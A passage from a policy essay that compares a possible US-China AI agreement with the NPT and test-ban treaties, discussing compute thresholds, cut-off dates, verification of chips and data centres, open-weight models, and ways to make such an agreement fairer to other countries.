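A future cut-off date could avoid some of these complaints, but developers would race to reach the threshold before it. If each of Mistral's 3,800 chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible figure for that generation, the company could train a model using 10²⁵ operations in about a month and one using 10²⁶ in about ten. South Korea's 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ in under four months, even if they were no faster. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a cut-off of 1 January 2027 would therefore exclude the Korean project, while a cut-off of 1 January 2028 might well admit it.

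In April 1967, the Soviets proposed that the NPT set a future cutoff date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state. Few countries could have taken advantage of it, because building a bomb from scratch takes years. If an AI agreement set a future cutoff, a government with enough chips could qualify as a frontier state with a single training run, and might pay for one just to get the status.

A past cutoff date would also be harder to verify for AI than it was for the NPT. Other countries could detect a nuclear test, so nobody seriously disputed who had carried one out before 1967. A developer could claim to have trained a huge model in 2024 and never released it. Even for published models, Epoch AI says its most confident estimates of training compute are accurate to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones to within a factor of thirty.

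The threshold would also become a worse measure of ability every year. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, largely because its developers chose their training data more carefully. As chips improve, more developers will also pass any fixed threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise it. If the threshold rose, France could become a frontier state one year and lose that status two years later, whereas the nuclear status it gained with its 1960 bomb never lapsed.

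### Where the comparison misleads

Private companies own most of today's AI, whereas governments owned the bombs of the 1960s. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A treaty between states could still constrain these companies, because governments can control them when they choose to, as the American order to Anthropic showed in June. But private ownership probably strengthens the charge of monopoly, because other countries can suspect that a safety rule exists to protect a few companies' profits, which de Gaulle had no reason to suspect of the test ban.

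Open-weight models are a more serious difference. A country that wanted a bomb had to build one, but anyone can run the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on their own machines (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). If countries can download a good model, they have less reason to resent the two that train the best ones. This holds only while companies keep releasing weights. The companies or their governments could stop the releases at any time, and a downloaded model does not give a country the means to train the next one.

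Copying also makes a single holdout more dangerous to the agreement. France's hydrogen bomb test in 1968 did not give the bomb to any other country. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep their most powerful models private and Mistral then published an equally capable one, everyone would have it. The superpowers could tolerate a French bomb, but Washington and Beijing might feel that they could not tolerate even one country staying out of an AI agreement. They could also put pressure on that country through its access to chips, a kind of leverage the superpowers never had over France's bomb.

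AI is also worth a great deal of money, while a nuclear arsenal only costs money, so governments would give up more by accepting limits and might resist harder. On this point, nuclear energy is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Italy, Japan and West Germany ratified the NPT late partly because they feared losing sales. Commercial value makes an agreement slower and harder to reach, but it did not prevent the NPT.

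Verification is a stronger objection. The LTBT covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and nobody can detect a training run in the same way. Computing power is somewhat easier to observe, because the largest data centres are enormous and one manufacturer makes nearly all the leading chips. Epoch estimated from outside that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. French officials similarly proposed counting missiles and aircraft.

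But chips are much smaller than bombers and easier to hide. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China through 2025. If an agreement relied on counts this uncertain, the two powers would be suspicious of each other, and even more suspicious of anyone who claimed to comply without signing.

AI's pace of change may be the best reason to distrust the comparison with nuclear treaties. France and China had 24 years to change their minds about the NPT. In August 2026, South Korea could claim the best AI model outside the two leading countries, and by October France had a rival claim. A treaty that took as long to negotiate as the NPT would regulate models that were no longer in use. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, is also unsure whether the United States and China will remain the only two leaders.

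However, the underlying resources change more slowly than the rankings. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of the world's AI computing power will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031, with Europe at about 5 per cent and all other countries outside the United States at about 11 per cent. If this is roughly right, the United States and China will still be far ahead in five years, even if the best model from the rest of the world changes every few months. Rules about chips and data centres could last longer than rules about particular models.

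### What the authors could do differently

The easiest improvement would be for the United States and China to consult other governments before settling the text. In 1967 the superpowers invited comments on the NPT only after they had closed its core to changes. The African Union already refuses to be what Turobov calls a "rule-taker" and wants a part in the drafting. Consultation would take time and give the two countries less control over the result. Poorer countries would probably ask for computing power and training in return for their support, since governments put such help first in the UN's consultation.

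Binding limits on the United States and China themselves would do more to answer the charge of monopoly. The two countries could agree to put their own strongest models through the same tests they asked of others by a fixed date, and to hold back any that failed. This would go further than the NPT's vague promise to negotiate. But Werbach observes that many of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, are also valuable to armies and spies, and that neither country is likely to give them up. The limits would therefore probably exempt military systems, and critics would quickly notice the exemption, as Zhou Enlai did with the one for underground tests.

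The United States and China could make their promises more credible by letting other members withdraw if either country broke its own. India and Sweden asked for something like this in the NPT talks, and the superpowers refused. But this would let either country wreck the whole agreement by breaking its promise, and it might be tempted to if it thought the other was gaining more.

An agreement would be fairer if it gave no country the status of frontier state. Its rules could apply to any model above a certain size or ability, wherever the developer was based, as the rules in the EU's AI Act already do within the EU market. Mistral and OpenAI would then face the same tests, and South Korea would not have to qualify as a frontier state before a deadline. National authorities could run the tests and accept one another's results.

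This would require the United States and China to give up their privileges. They would have to accept foreign certificates, and perhaps foreign inspectors, and they could no longer limit the number of countries that build frontier AI. They would not agree to this if their real aim was to keep that number small.

They could instead leave the inequality in place and compensate for it with guaranteed access. Winter-Levy and Leicht want Washington to stop threatening to withhold access to AI, export useful systems, and set security standards that would let allies use even sensitive models. Their aim is to win the United States allies in its competition with China, but a similar guarantee might make a joint agreement easier to accept. The United States would have to give up the power it used in June, or at least promise to use it only under agreed conditions. It would also run a greater risk of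 theft or misuse.

China would have particular trouble defending an unequal agreement, because it would be helping to write the kind of treaty it once called "thoroughly unequal". It could also treat other countries as the Soviet Union treated China in 1959, when Moscow withdrew its nuclear help while negotiating with the United States. If Beijing agreed with Washington to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, countries that had built on those models would lose Chinese help for the sake of a deal between two rival powers.

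China also has less reason than the United States to want a fixed rank. It qualifies under only two of the four versions of the cut-off clause, and under one of those by a margin smaller than the likely error. It still depends heavily on chips that the United States can withhold. Rules that applied equally to every developer would protect China from a clause that American negotiators could write to its disadvantage, and would be more consistent with what it told other countries in the 1960s. But Chinese laboratories would have to submit to the same inspection as everyone else's.
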